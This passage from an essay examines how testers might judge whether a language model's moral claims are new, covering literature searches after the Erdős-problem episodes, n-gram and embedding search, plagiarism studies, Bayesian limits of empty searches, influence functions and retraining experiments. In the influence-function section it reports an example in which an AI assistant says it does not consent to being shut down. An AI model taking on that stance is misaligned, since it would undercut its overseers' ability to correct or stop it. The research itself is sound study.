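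Queloz claims only that ethics is partly like this, which doesn't rule out the test. Singer's argument starts from what his readers already accept about race and infants, and its force comes from the demand for consistency. A pluralist can resist the conclusion by saying that loyalty to one's own species is a separate value to be weighed against suffering. But the pluralist does need some reply of this kind, and a model could discover that need from older text.

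Parfit's problem fits the pluralist picture even better. It arises from the beliefs that an act can be wrong only if it makes someone worse off, that depletion makes nobody worse off, and that depletion is wrong. All three can seem true, but they can't all be true. Recognising the conflict takes only ordinary inference from facts and beliefs that people had in 1930. Resolving it may require judging which belief matters most, and on Queloz's view the training text need not settle that. This is another reason to score talkie on whether it finds the problem, not on how it solves it.

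Testers could also check Queloz's claim directly by removing matched sets of factual and moral ideas from a model's training text, leaving in everything from which a person could infer them, and comparing how often the model recovers each kind. If it recovered the factual ideas much more often, that would give Queloz's claim some support. If it recovered both kinds equally often, the result would be harder to interpret. A pluralist could reply that the testers had picked moral ideas that happen to follow from others, and a holdout test can hardly use any other kind.

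## Searching the record for an earlier statement of the idea

A holdout test needs a model trained for the purpose. When an ordinary model produces a surprising claim, the usual check is to look for an earlier statement of it. The best-known failure to check came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand of them and marks each as solved or open.

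Weil later deleted the post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" on his site only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found papers that solved ten of the problems listed there as open.

The mathematicians who ran the searches had been more careful. In an earlier post, Mark Sellke of OpenAI had described the ten problems as "listed as open". *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a first-hand account, explains that the prompt included a link to the problem or a picture of it, and told GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution despite the "open" label. So Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, overcorrects in writing that the model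 scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. The model searched for existing solutions because the mathematicians had asked it to, and Weil misdescribed the result.

### What later checks found

A similar mistake followed two months later. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 and presented it as the first open Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out within hours that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder, saying he had "fallen for this twice now".

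Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give the most careful count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Human mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of its answers. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 50 technically correct but not answers to the question Erdős had meant to ask, usually because Aletheia had misunderstood a term. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and nine of those problems already had published solutions. Of those nine, Aletheia located the published solution itself for five. For the other four it wrote its own solution, and people later found an earlier one.

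That left four apparently new solutions, two of them partial. Feng and colleagues had earlier counted nine, and the number fell because of what turned up in the literature, not because of mistakes in the mathematics. Checking the literature took them longer than any other step, and they still call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) repeats the count of four, so it has held up so far. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, also dropped a problem after a second review found the answer in the literature.

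Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians rarely duplicate published work in this way. They suspect it keeps happening with AI because the solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had produced them. Problem 1089, for example, is answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realized that it solved a problem. An overlooked earlier statement of a moral idea is probably similar, perhaps one sentence in a letter or sermon by someone who did not think the idea worth writing up separately.

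A model's failure to mention a source does not show that an idea is new. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years, and after some false starts it produced an elegant proof. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same argument nearly three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the question from scratch, it named Alon's paper. Feng and colleagues call the risk of a model repeating published work without credit "subconscious plagiarism". Finding Alon's paper does not prove that GPT-5 got the proof from it. Testing that would require estimating how training documents influence an output.

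### Searching for the same words

Whoever lets another person come to depend on an unpromised favour must give fair warning before withdrawing it. This is the duty of the woman in the earlier example who drives her neighbour to the clinic. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a close precursor. Scanlon holds that if someone has deliberately or carelessly led another person to expect a certain action, and has good reason to think that the other will suffer a significant loss if it does not happen, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning is one such step. A tester who has never read Scanlon would have to find this passage by searching.

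The quickest method looks for identical wording. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe an engine that can find any sequence of words in five trillion tokens of text. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. For the text "to be or not to be", the sorted list is

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
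5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Both occurrences of "to be" are now next to each other, in lines 5 and 6. To find them, the program looks at the middle of the list, works out which half must contain the phrase, and repeats this with that half. Even in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, about 40 halvings are enough. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The engine stores positions instead of copying out the text for each line, so the whole index takes only seven bytes per token.

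*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this engine to the answers of OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all the training data. The largest model's data contains 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training text. The program first finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps the least probable passages, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer, because a long run of unusual words is more likely to be interesting than a common phrase such as "on the other hand". It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlaps, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds.

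For the neighbour's case, OLMoTrace would probably find "come to depend on" and "give fair warning" in documents on other subjects. It would probably miss Scanlon, who writes about expectations and losses, not favours and warnings. Searching for the label "silent withdrawal" would be worse, since Scanlon doesn't use it and other writers may use it for something unrelated.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tracing code. Renaming the variables in a piece of code doesn't change what it does, but it breaks up the matching text. In preliminary experiments, OLMoTrace did well on renamed snippets of seven tokens. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored between 29.7 and 45.3 points below a rival method, on a percentage scale that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Longer snippets contain more renamed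 variables, which made the source harder to find. The source of a paraphrased moral argument would presumably be at least as hard to find, because a paraphrase can change every word.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral reasoning and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The low overlap does not show that the decisions were original. A decision may be only a few words long, which leaves little room for matches, and a model can take a verdict from a document without copying its sentences.

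The Creativity Index turns the same kind of search into a score. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, start from the share of a text's words that are not part of any matching run of L or more words:

uniq(L) = (words outside every matching run of at least L words) / (all words in the text)

The index is the sum of these shares over a range of values of L. Suppose a 20-word moral claim contains a single eight-word run that also occurs on the web. For L from 5 to 8, the share is 12/20, or 0.6, and for any larger L it is 1. Summing from 5 to 12 gives

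4 × 0.6 + 4 × 1 = 6.4

out of a possible 8. If someone rewords the claim so that no run of five words matches, its score rises to 8, although the idea is the same. Words strung together at random would also score close to 8.

Lu and colleagues compared professional writers and historical figures with models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, and found that the humans' index was 66.2% higher on average. When they also counted close paraphrases of short snippets as matches, the gap for novels widened from 52.2% to 102.5%. The index is a reasonable measure of how original a text's wording is, but a high score is almost no evidence of whether the neighbour's duty is new.

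### Searching for the same meaning

Searching by meaning makes paraphrases easier to find. A program converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the query and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest.

Mathematicians now have several large search engines of this kind. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) covers 9.2 million statements and represents each by a short description in plain language, because a formula is hard to match with a question. A theorem also often makes no sense without definitions given pages earlier. In *Matlas*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a program that traces these dependencies and writes the definitions into the statement before indexing it. Their collection contains 435,000 papers and 1,900 textbooks, according to *AI for Mathematics*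 (2026).

An index of moral claims would need the same preparation. The sentence "In such a case he owes them a warning" might be exactly what a tester is looking for, but its embedding would be of little use unless someone had first added a description of the case.

Even then, the search would return far too many passages. Many passages about letting people down, notice periods for tenants, exhausted carers or ending a friendship are somewhat similar to the claim about the neighbour. If only one passage in 100,000 passed the similarity threshold, a collection of a billion passages would still produce 10,000 candidates. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but might exclude Scanlon's principle, which is abstract and doesn't mention a clinic, neighbour or favour. Embeddings also tend to place a claim near its denial, so a passage arguing that she owes him nothing could easily rank above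 one arguing that she has a duty to him.

Testers can narrow the list a little by checking dates. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which describes an automatic novelty check for mathematics, discards any match more recent than the work under examination, since a later work cannot be its source. A moral search needs this filter because people post models' answers online, and a tester could mistake a copy of the model's own claim for an earlier statement of it. These copies also affect later tests. *OEIS Open* (2026) warns that once someone has resolved a conjecture, the proof may enter the training data of future models. Likewise, if the claim about the neighbour became widely known, a later model's repeating it would not be evidence of moral knowledge absent from its training data.

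These tools mostly compare statements. *PriorProof* (2026) instead scores how unusual a formal proof's route is, given the library of proofs that existed when it was written. A tester would want something close to this for a new argument with an old conclusion. The method works because a formal proof records every earlier result it uses, but moral arguments have no such record. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns that even in mathematics, absence from the library is "not a general novelty certificate".

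### Letting a model read the candidates

A language model can read the candidates and judge whether each one makes the same claim. For example, GPT-5 found solutions to two Erdős problems that a search by wording would probably have missed. The solution to Problem 515 was in a paper that never mentions Erdős or his problem and proves a more general result in different vocabulary. Problem 1043 was settled by a brief side comment in a paper, which even a published review of that paper had missed, and most of the underlying work was in an earlier paper in German.

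For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a paper showing that certain graphs have a large part that splits into two sides, with no connections within either side. The paper did not quite contain the answer, but GPT-5 added the missing step, that the larger side is what Erdős had asked for. Any mathematician can verify that this step is trivial, so it's fair to say that the paper contained the solution.

In ethics, the step missing from an earlier passage may be the new idea. If the model searching the record is allowed to add its own steps, it can find almost any duty in "do as you would be done by", including the neighbour's right to notice and the abolition of slavery. The tester would have to tell it to count only what a passage states, and to quote the words that state it.

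Even a good reader would find it hard to decide whether Scanlon's principle already states the model's idea. The principle applies only when the other person stands to suffer a significant loss, but the neighbour can afford a taxi and may lose only an anxious hour on the telephone. If that hour counts as a significant loss, the model has restated Scanlon's principle in plainer words; otherwise, it has extended the principle slightly.

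A reader that wrongly accepts 1% of 10,000 candidates will report about 100 false precursors, and a person must check them all. Even a good reader will miss any passage that the search didn't retrieve.

### Experts who expected to find a source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested how often people can find uncredited sources for machine-written research ideas. They told 13 experts in natural language processing to presume plagiarism and look for it in 50 documents written by language models. Thirty-six were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and the other 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to demonstrate their systems.

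Each document received a score from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that corresponds point by point to one or two existing papers. A 4 meant that much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier ones. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the supposed sources, who confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if it includes the cases in which those researchers could not be reached.

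In an earlier study, experts who had not been told to expect plagiarism rated machine-written proposals as more novel than proposals by people. Gupta and Pruthi included the four machine-written proposals that this study had made public. One received a confirmed 5 and another a confirmed 4. The proposal that received the 5 had renamed a standard object, a "weighted adjacency matrix", as a "resonance graph", which was enough to get it past reviewers who were not looking for a source. A label like "silent withdrawal" could mislead a moral philosopher in the same way.

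The design has some weaknesses. Experts who expect plagiarism will sometimes see it where there is none, and in four cases the supposed source's own authors lowered the score by two points or more. The experts also had no human proposals to examine, so nobody can say whether 24% is unusual, since graduate students borrow too. The result is still strong evidence that an expert's first impression of novelty means little unless the expert has searched for earlier work.

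Gupta and Pruthi also measured how well automatic methods find a known source. GPT-4o wrote disguised versions of 480 papers, and two models tried to detect the copying in three settings. In one setting, the model searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and compared the disguised version with the most relevant results.

| Setting | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| With the source paper supplied | 88.8% | 89.0% |
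| From memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| With a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |

OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, each caught none of the 36 disguised papers they received.

The models usually recognised the copying once they had the source, so most failures came from not finding it. If GPT-4o recognises the copying 89% of the time when it has the source, its detection rate of 68.5% implies that its search found about 77% of the sources (0.685 / 0.89). Finding the source of a moral claim would be harder. The 480 papers came from searches of Semantic Scholar, so all of them were in the database, and each disguised proposal copied a single paper. A moral claim may combine several sources, or restate one that no database contains.

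### How much an empty search shows

The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find something. Let p be the probability, before the search, that an earlier statement exists, and let d be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds it if it does. Suppose also that the search never mistakes an unrelated passage for a precursor. By Bayes' theorem, after an empty search

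P(an earlier statement exists) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

In the trial by Feng and colleagues, nine of 13 correct answers were already in print, which suggests that p is about 70% for obscure problems in mathematics. For an everyday moral duty, p seems higher, perhaps 90%, since almost everyone has had a reason to think about letting people down. The table shows these probabilities after a search that finds nothing.

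| Detection rate | Starting from 70% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 90% |
| 51.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search) | 53% | 81% |
| 68.5% (GPT-4o with a search) | 42% | 74% |
| 89% (GPT-4o with the source supplied) | 20% | 50% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% |

Even at GPT-4o's rate of finding precursors, an empty search lowers the probability that someone stated the neighbour's duty before only from 90% to 74%. To lower it to 5%, the search would have to find about 99.4% of all precursors.

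Newer models probably search much better than these two, which date from 2024, but they can't find texts that are missing from the collections they search. If a fifth of all precursors are missing, even a perfect search has only an 80% chance of finding a precursor that exists. If that search finds nothing, a starting probability of 90% that a precursor exists falls only to 64%. Repeating the search with another model does not help, because it will miss the same texts.

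The makers of the best-known commercial models do not publish their training data, so a tester has to search a substitute, such as the open web. The real data may also include material that was never posted online, like licensed books and post-training text (some of it written by other models). The model could have learned the neighbour's duty from any of this material, and an outsider would be unable to find the source. This weakens the tester's case if the aim is to show that the idea was absent from the data.

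The model almost certainly has not learned from unscanned letters, most untranslated manuscripts or moral teaching passed on by word of mouth, so finding the idea there shows only that it is not new to humanity. But a spoken proverb can reach the training data through an anthropologist's notes, in words that its speakers never used.

A tester can estimate d, the search's detection rate, by collecting moral claims with known precursors, having someone restate them in fresh language, and counting how often the search finds the older text. The estimate will be somewhat too high because the known precursors are the ones that were easiest to find. Reporting an empty search with this estimate is still better than reporting it with no detection rate.

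### Patents and mathematics have the same problem

Other fields accept that a search can miss an earlier source. A patent examiner searches for a limited time and can grant the patent if nothing turns up, but a competitor can later have it cancelled by producing an older document. In mathematics, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026, Terence Tao wrote that the result was not in the existing literature "to the best of our knowledge". He, Bloom and others have also posted failed searches on the Erdős website, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes these as a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. It would be unreasonable to demand more certainty that a moral claim is new than that a theorem is new.

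This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an empty search is worthless. A moral claim can also count as new until someone finds a precursor. But the provisional label means more in patent law and mathematics, because people there have reasons to challenge it. A company can save a great deal of money by finding the document that defeats a competitor's patent. Readers of Bloom's website found Erdős's own solution to Problem 333 within hours, and the number of new results reported by Feng and colleagues fell again after they made their work public. Nobody has a comparable reason to look for the first person who said that a neighbour deserves notice, so a moral claim could keep the label for years simply because no one had tried to challenge it.

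A tester could create such a reason by publishing the claim with a list of the collections searched and offering a prize for its earliest known statement. Judging the entries would be harder than in mathematics, where specialists can usually agree on whether an old theorem settles a problem. The first entry might well be Scanlon's principle. To assess it, the judges would have to decide whether a man who can afford a taxi has suffered a significant loss.

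## Tracing a moral claim to the documents that taught it

Even if a search finds Scanlon's principle in a model's training data, the model may have learned the neighbour's duty from many advice columns, and might have given the same answer if Scanlon had never written his book. Training-data attribution tries to settle this by estimating how the answer would have changed if a particular document had been missing from training.

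A training document may have greatly influenced an answer that it barely resembles, and even the most similar document may have had no effect. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) therefore aims to trace causal influence rather than shared wording. It also notes that an open-ended answer can combine features of many documents, so it may have no single source.

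The direct way to measure a document's influence on a model is to train the model twice, with and without the document. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) did this for 194-token passages, each placed in one row of one batch of training text. The two runs had to be bit-for-bit identical until that batch, and no randomness could enter afterwards. Testing one document this way takes a full pretraining run, and large models learn from billions of documents, so researchers usually estimate the effect instead.

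### How influence functions work

The main method of estimation, influence functions, comes from the statistics of the 1970s. It starts from the finished model and works out what would happen if one document had counted for slightly more in training. The calculation needs three quantities:

- q, the gradient for the output. This is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, and each number gives the rate at which the log probability of the claim rises as that parameter increases.
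- g, the gradient for the document. This is the same kind of list for the log probability of the document.
- H, the Hessian. This is a square table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. The loss on a document is its negative log probability.

Giving the document an extra weight ε pulls the parameters in the direction g with strength ε. They do not move far, because any move makes the model worse at predicting the rest of its training data. A shift of δ creates an opposing pull of Hδ, so the parameters come to rest where Hδ = εg, which means that δ = εH⁻¹g. Multiplying this shift by q gives its effect on the claim:

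change in log probability of the claim ≈ ε × qᵀH⁻¹g

The document's influence on the claim is qᵀH⁻¹g. In a training set of N documents, each has a weight of 1/N, so removing one means setting ε = −1/N.

A model with only two parameters shows why the inverse Hessian matters. Let q = (1, 1), and let H have 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rest of the training data then holds the first parameter firmly in place and the second only loosely. Document A has the gradient (3, 0), and document B has (1, 1). Their influences are

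A: 1 × 3/4 + 1 × 0/0.5 = 0.75

B: 1 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/0.5 = 2.25

Just multiplying the gradients would have given A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, which is the wrong order. A has a large gradient on a parameter that hardly moves, while B also has a gradient on one that moves easily. With 1,000 training documents, removing B would lower the claim's log probability by 2.25/1,000, making the claim about 0.2% less probable.

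### Making the calculation possible

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the largest, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries, but the two smaller tables have two million in total. They also left the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, out of the calculation and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

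A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes training has reached the single lowest point of the loss. Developers stop earlier, and there may be no single lowest point, so H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replaced H with a related table that has no downward curvature and added a small constant to its diagonal. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. The result describes how the finished model would respond to a nudge while staying close to its present state, not what a new training run would have produced. If much of the model's later learning depended on a concept from an early document, this estimate could miss most of that document's effect.

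### What larger models draw on

Grosse and colleagues compared four models, the smallest with 810 million parameters. In one case, an AI assistant does not consent to being shut down and says it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. These two passages share a theme with the answer but few of its words. The answer came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, so the passages show what could have made a model able to produce such an answer, rather than why the assistant gave it.

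Another case is closer to a moral judgement. A user proposes that an assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" take turns having priority, and the assistant calls this a terrible idea. The passage that most influenced the largest model's response discussed how to design the objectives of an advanced AI, but not this particular proposal. It seems to have supplied reasons relevant to the verdict, as a legal textbook might for the neighbour's duty.

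Influence was also widely spread. In the eight outputs examined for this, no passage had an influence above 1, the level at which adding another copy of the passage would make the output about 2.7 times as probable. A whole answer contains much more information than any one passage contributed, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to produce these outputs from many passages.

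They found that a training passage had much influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer, which complicates tracing a moral claim. A set of English sentences followed by their Chinese translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Chinese task, but only 0.030 when the Chinese came first. An essay that states a duty before describing the case could therefore score poorly for a question that describes the case and asks the model for the duty.

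In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same approximation to compare reasoning with factual recall. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers of two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple math problems, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

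| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

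Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a procedure instead of retrieving answers. They also consider the opposite explanation, that the models relied on rare documents missing from the sample of 5 million. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain some of the answers and these had little influence. For sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, they are surely right. The same explanation would be harder to dismiss for an unusual moral claim, which is more likely than simple arithmetic to depend on a rare document.

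### How accurate the estimates are

These findings depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour correspondingly.

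Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test on small models. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text with every sentence that had a certain property removed. They took the outputs that only the full model got right and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. For four grammatical patterns, the removed sentences made up 30% to 86% of the top ten in the best results. For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, the best results were 35% and 26% on two collections of text.

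Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks the pattern in "the boy hurt himself" but could help a model learn it. The results for facts were more discouraging. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. For the neighbour's duty, the equivalent would be a list of documents about neighbours and clinics, few of which discuss duties.

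Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, identified one cause of such failures. The more often the training data repeated a fact, the worse the methods were at finding the documents that taught it. The researchers taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one, and varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that each method ranked in its top N. As N increased, this share fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for another method, TRAK.

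Part of the problem is that the usual training loss produces a gradient for each token proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.5 when p is 50%, but only 0.01 when p is 99%. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore add almost nothing to the document's score, and irrelevant words outweigh them. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

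They then checked the improvement on real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. With EK-FAC, accuracy fell by 46%, compared with 30% under the old scoring. So the estimates do contain causal information, and better scoring extracts more of it. But a simple word search beat most of the original methods on the invented facts, because the made-up names were easy to match.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) measures accuracy with a common metric, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its data, in this case 100 subsets that each contain half. For each subset, they add up the estimated influences of its documents, then check whether the totals rank the retrained models correctly. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking. This is a fair test of average accuracy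 but a poor one for common opinions. If 900 documents state the same opinion, a random half of the data will almost always contain between 400 and 500 of them, so none of the retrained models will show what happens when all 900 are missing.

### Three patterns of influence

To apply attribution to the neighbour's duty, a tester first has to decide which output to trace. The probability of the whole answer depends on its grammar, tone and setting as well as its verdict. Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by subtracting a document's influence on a wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. A moral version would be

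contrast = influence on "she owes him notice" − influence on "she owes him nothing"

A document about clinic opening hours might make both sentences slightly more probable and so get a contrast near zero. A document that favours the duty would get a positive contrast.

The clearest result would be a single document with a far higher contrast than any other. If it is an old advice column telling volunteer drivers to warn their passengers before quitting, the model probably learned the duty there, and the claim is not new. The tester would have to read the document to check, since a high contrast doesn't show that it states the claim. The document might only explain how people come to depend on favours, which is one of the argument's premises.

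The best evidence of novelty would be that many documents supply premises but none states the conclusion. The influential documents might include a legal casebook on abandoned rescues, a nursing manual that warns about patients who come to rely on a visitor, and an essay on notice periods for tenants. The model would then seem to have combined them. The tester could also ask about the uncle who stops writing and the friend who stops renewing an informal loan, as Ruis and colleagues asked about different slopes. If the same documents influenced all three verdicts, but not answers to similar questions that don't involve reliance, the model would probably be applying a general form of argument. This would be evidence that the model produced the conclusion, but it would not establish that the conclusion was absent from the training data, because a document that the tester had not scored could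 still state it.

Influence could also be spread thinly over thousands of documents, with none standing out. A common opinion would produce this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that a claim is original. Suppose the probability that a model gives to a verdict equals the share of relevant documents that agree with it. If one document in ten says that the driver owes notice, the probability is 10%, and removing that document reduces it to zero. If 900 in 1,000 say so, the probability is 90%, and removing one of them reduces it to 899/999, or 89.99%. Each of the 900 seems to have almost no influence because the model would have learned the same thing from the others. The loss function reduces each document's apparent influence further, because the model already predicts a popular opinion with confidence, which shrinks the gradients for the words that state it.

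Thin influence may also mean that the tester missed the source. If a model learned from 5 trillion tokens, a sample of 2.5 billion, the size Ruis and colleagues used, would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of including a given document that stated the duty. Even with 20 such documents, the chance of including at least one would be only about 1%. The tester could use a text search to choose documents to score, but that would again favor similar wording, which attribution was supposed to avoid. The source could also be in the post-training data, but both Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues calculated influence only for pretraining text.

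### Removing the documents and training again

A tester can tell whether an opinion is common or original by removing all the documents that express it and retraining the model. Adding up influence scores is a poor substitute, because each score estimates the effect of removing one document while the others remain. In the example with 900 documents, removing any one appears to lower the probability that the model states the opinion by about 0.01 of a percentage point, so the scores add up to about 9 points. Removing all 900 lowers the probability from 90% to zero.

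Linguists have used this approach to study how models learn grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The models still learned to accept such phrases, because the text contained related constructions. A tester would hope for roughly the same result with a moral claim, where the model puts together a claim it has never read from parts it has read. But when Oba and colleagues added made-up words to the training text, models learned the grammar of these words from direct examples and not from indirect ones.

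Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find the sentences that supply indirect evidence for 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the training text), and retrained from scratch. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. Removing the influential sentences did more damage than the control did for every pattern in all five of the models they started from, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. The median loss on other patterns was only 0.3 points.

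This is the best evidence so far that influence functions can find the parts from which a model builds something it has not seen. But Dai and colleagues kept the direct examples in the training text when they removed the indirect evidence, so they did not show that the indirect evidence was enough on its own. The largest losses were mostly for patterns that the models had barely learned. The models also had only 67 million parameters, yet training 270 of them took most of about 5,700 GPU hours. Even one retraining of a model large enough to discuss the neighbour's duty would be very expensive.

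Removing documents can also improve a model's answers for the wrong reason. In the factual tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, the filtered model got some facts right that the full model had got wrong. For example, filtering removed most mentions of Warsaw, which made the model less likely to name it instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Filtering out a moral debate removes the arguments on both sides. A model that has never read a defence of some practice may condemn it more readily, and this could be mistaken for insight.

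### Schneider's test for consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed removing a topic to test for consciousness instead. Their AI Consciousness Test, described in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, examines how readily a system grasps ideas that people understand through their own experience. At the lowest level, a tester asks the system whether it thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self. Harder questions concern minds that swap bodies, life after death, and why there is any experience at all. At the most demanding level, the system has to invent and use such a concept without relying on human ideas.

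A system that had read about consciousness could pass a test for it by imitation. Schneider and Turner therefore propose "boxing in" the system before the test by denying it access to the internet and to any knowledge of the world, especially of consciousness and neuroscience. They regard passing as sufficient evidence of consciousness but not as a requirement for it, since infants and animals would fail.

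A language model could not take the test in this form, because without any human text it would have no language. Another article in Scientific American says that present chatbots are far from boxed in, since they have learned from scientific work on consciousness and from internet posts full of people's hopes and anxieties. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to filter out explicit discussion of consciousness and keep the rest. Sceptics could reply that every novel and private letter still contains information about what it is like to be human, so no filter could satisfy them without removing nearly everything.

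This objection is less damaging to a moral test. Schneider and Turner want evidence that a system is conscious, so they need to rule out that it is only reproducing patterns in human text. A tester of moral claims can accept that the model worked entirely from human text, because the test is whether that text already stated the conclusion. The tester can at least try to remove statements of the conclusion while leaving its premises.

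### Removing animal ethics but keeping cruelty and fairness

To test whether a model can work out that it is wrong to cause an animal serious pain for a trivial reason, a tester could filter out animal ethics and keep everything people have written about cruelty and fairness to one another. Unlike a cutoff date, this filter keeps modern science and most modern text, so the model need not be weak. The model would still learn that torturing prisoners is wrong, that people should not suffer for what they can't help, and, from veterinary textbooks, that dogs and pigs feel pain. It would have to apply the moral principles to the animals on its own.

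Four models would show whether the verdict depends on that step. The table gives the simplest predictions, and real results would probably fall between them.

| Removed from the training text | If the model extends principles about people to animals | If it learned the verdict from text about animals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Condemns the act | Condemns the act |
| Animal ethics | Condemns the act | Does not |
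| Cruelty and fairness between people | Does not | Condemns the act |
| Both | Does not | Does not |

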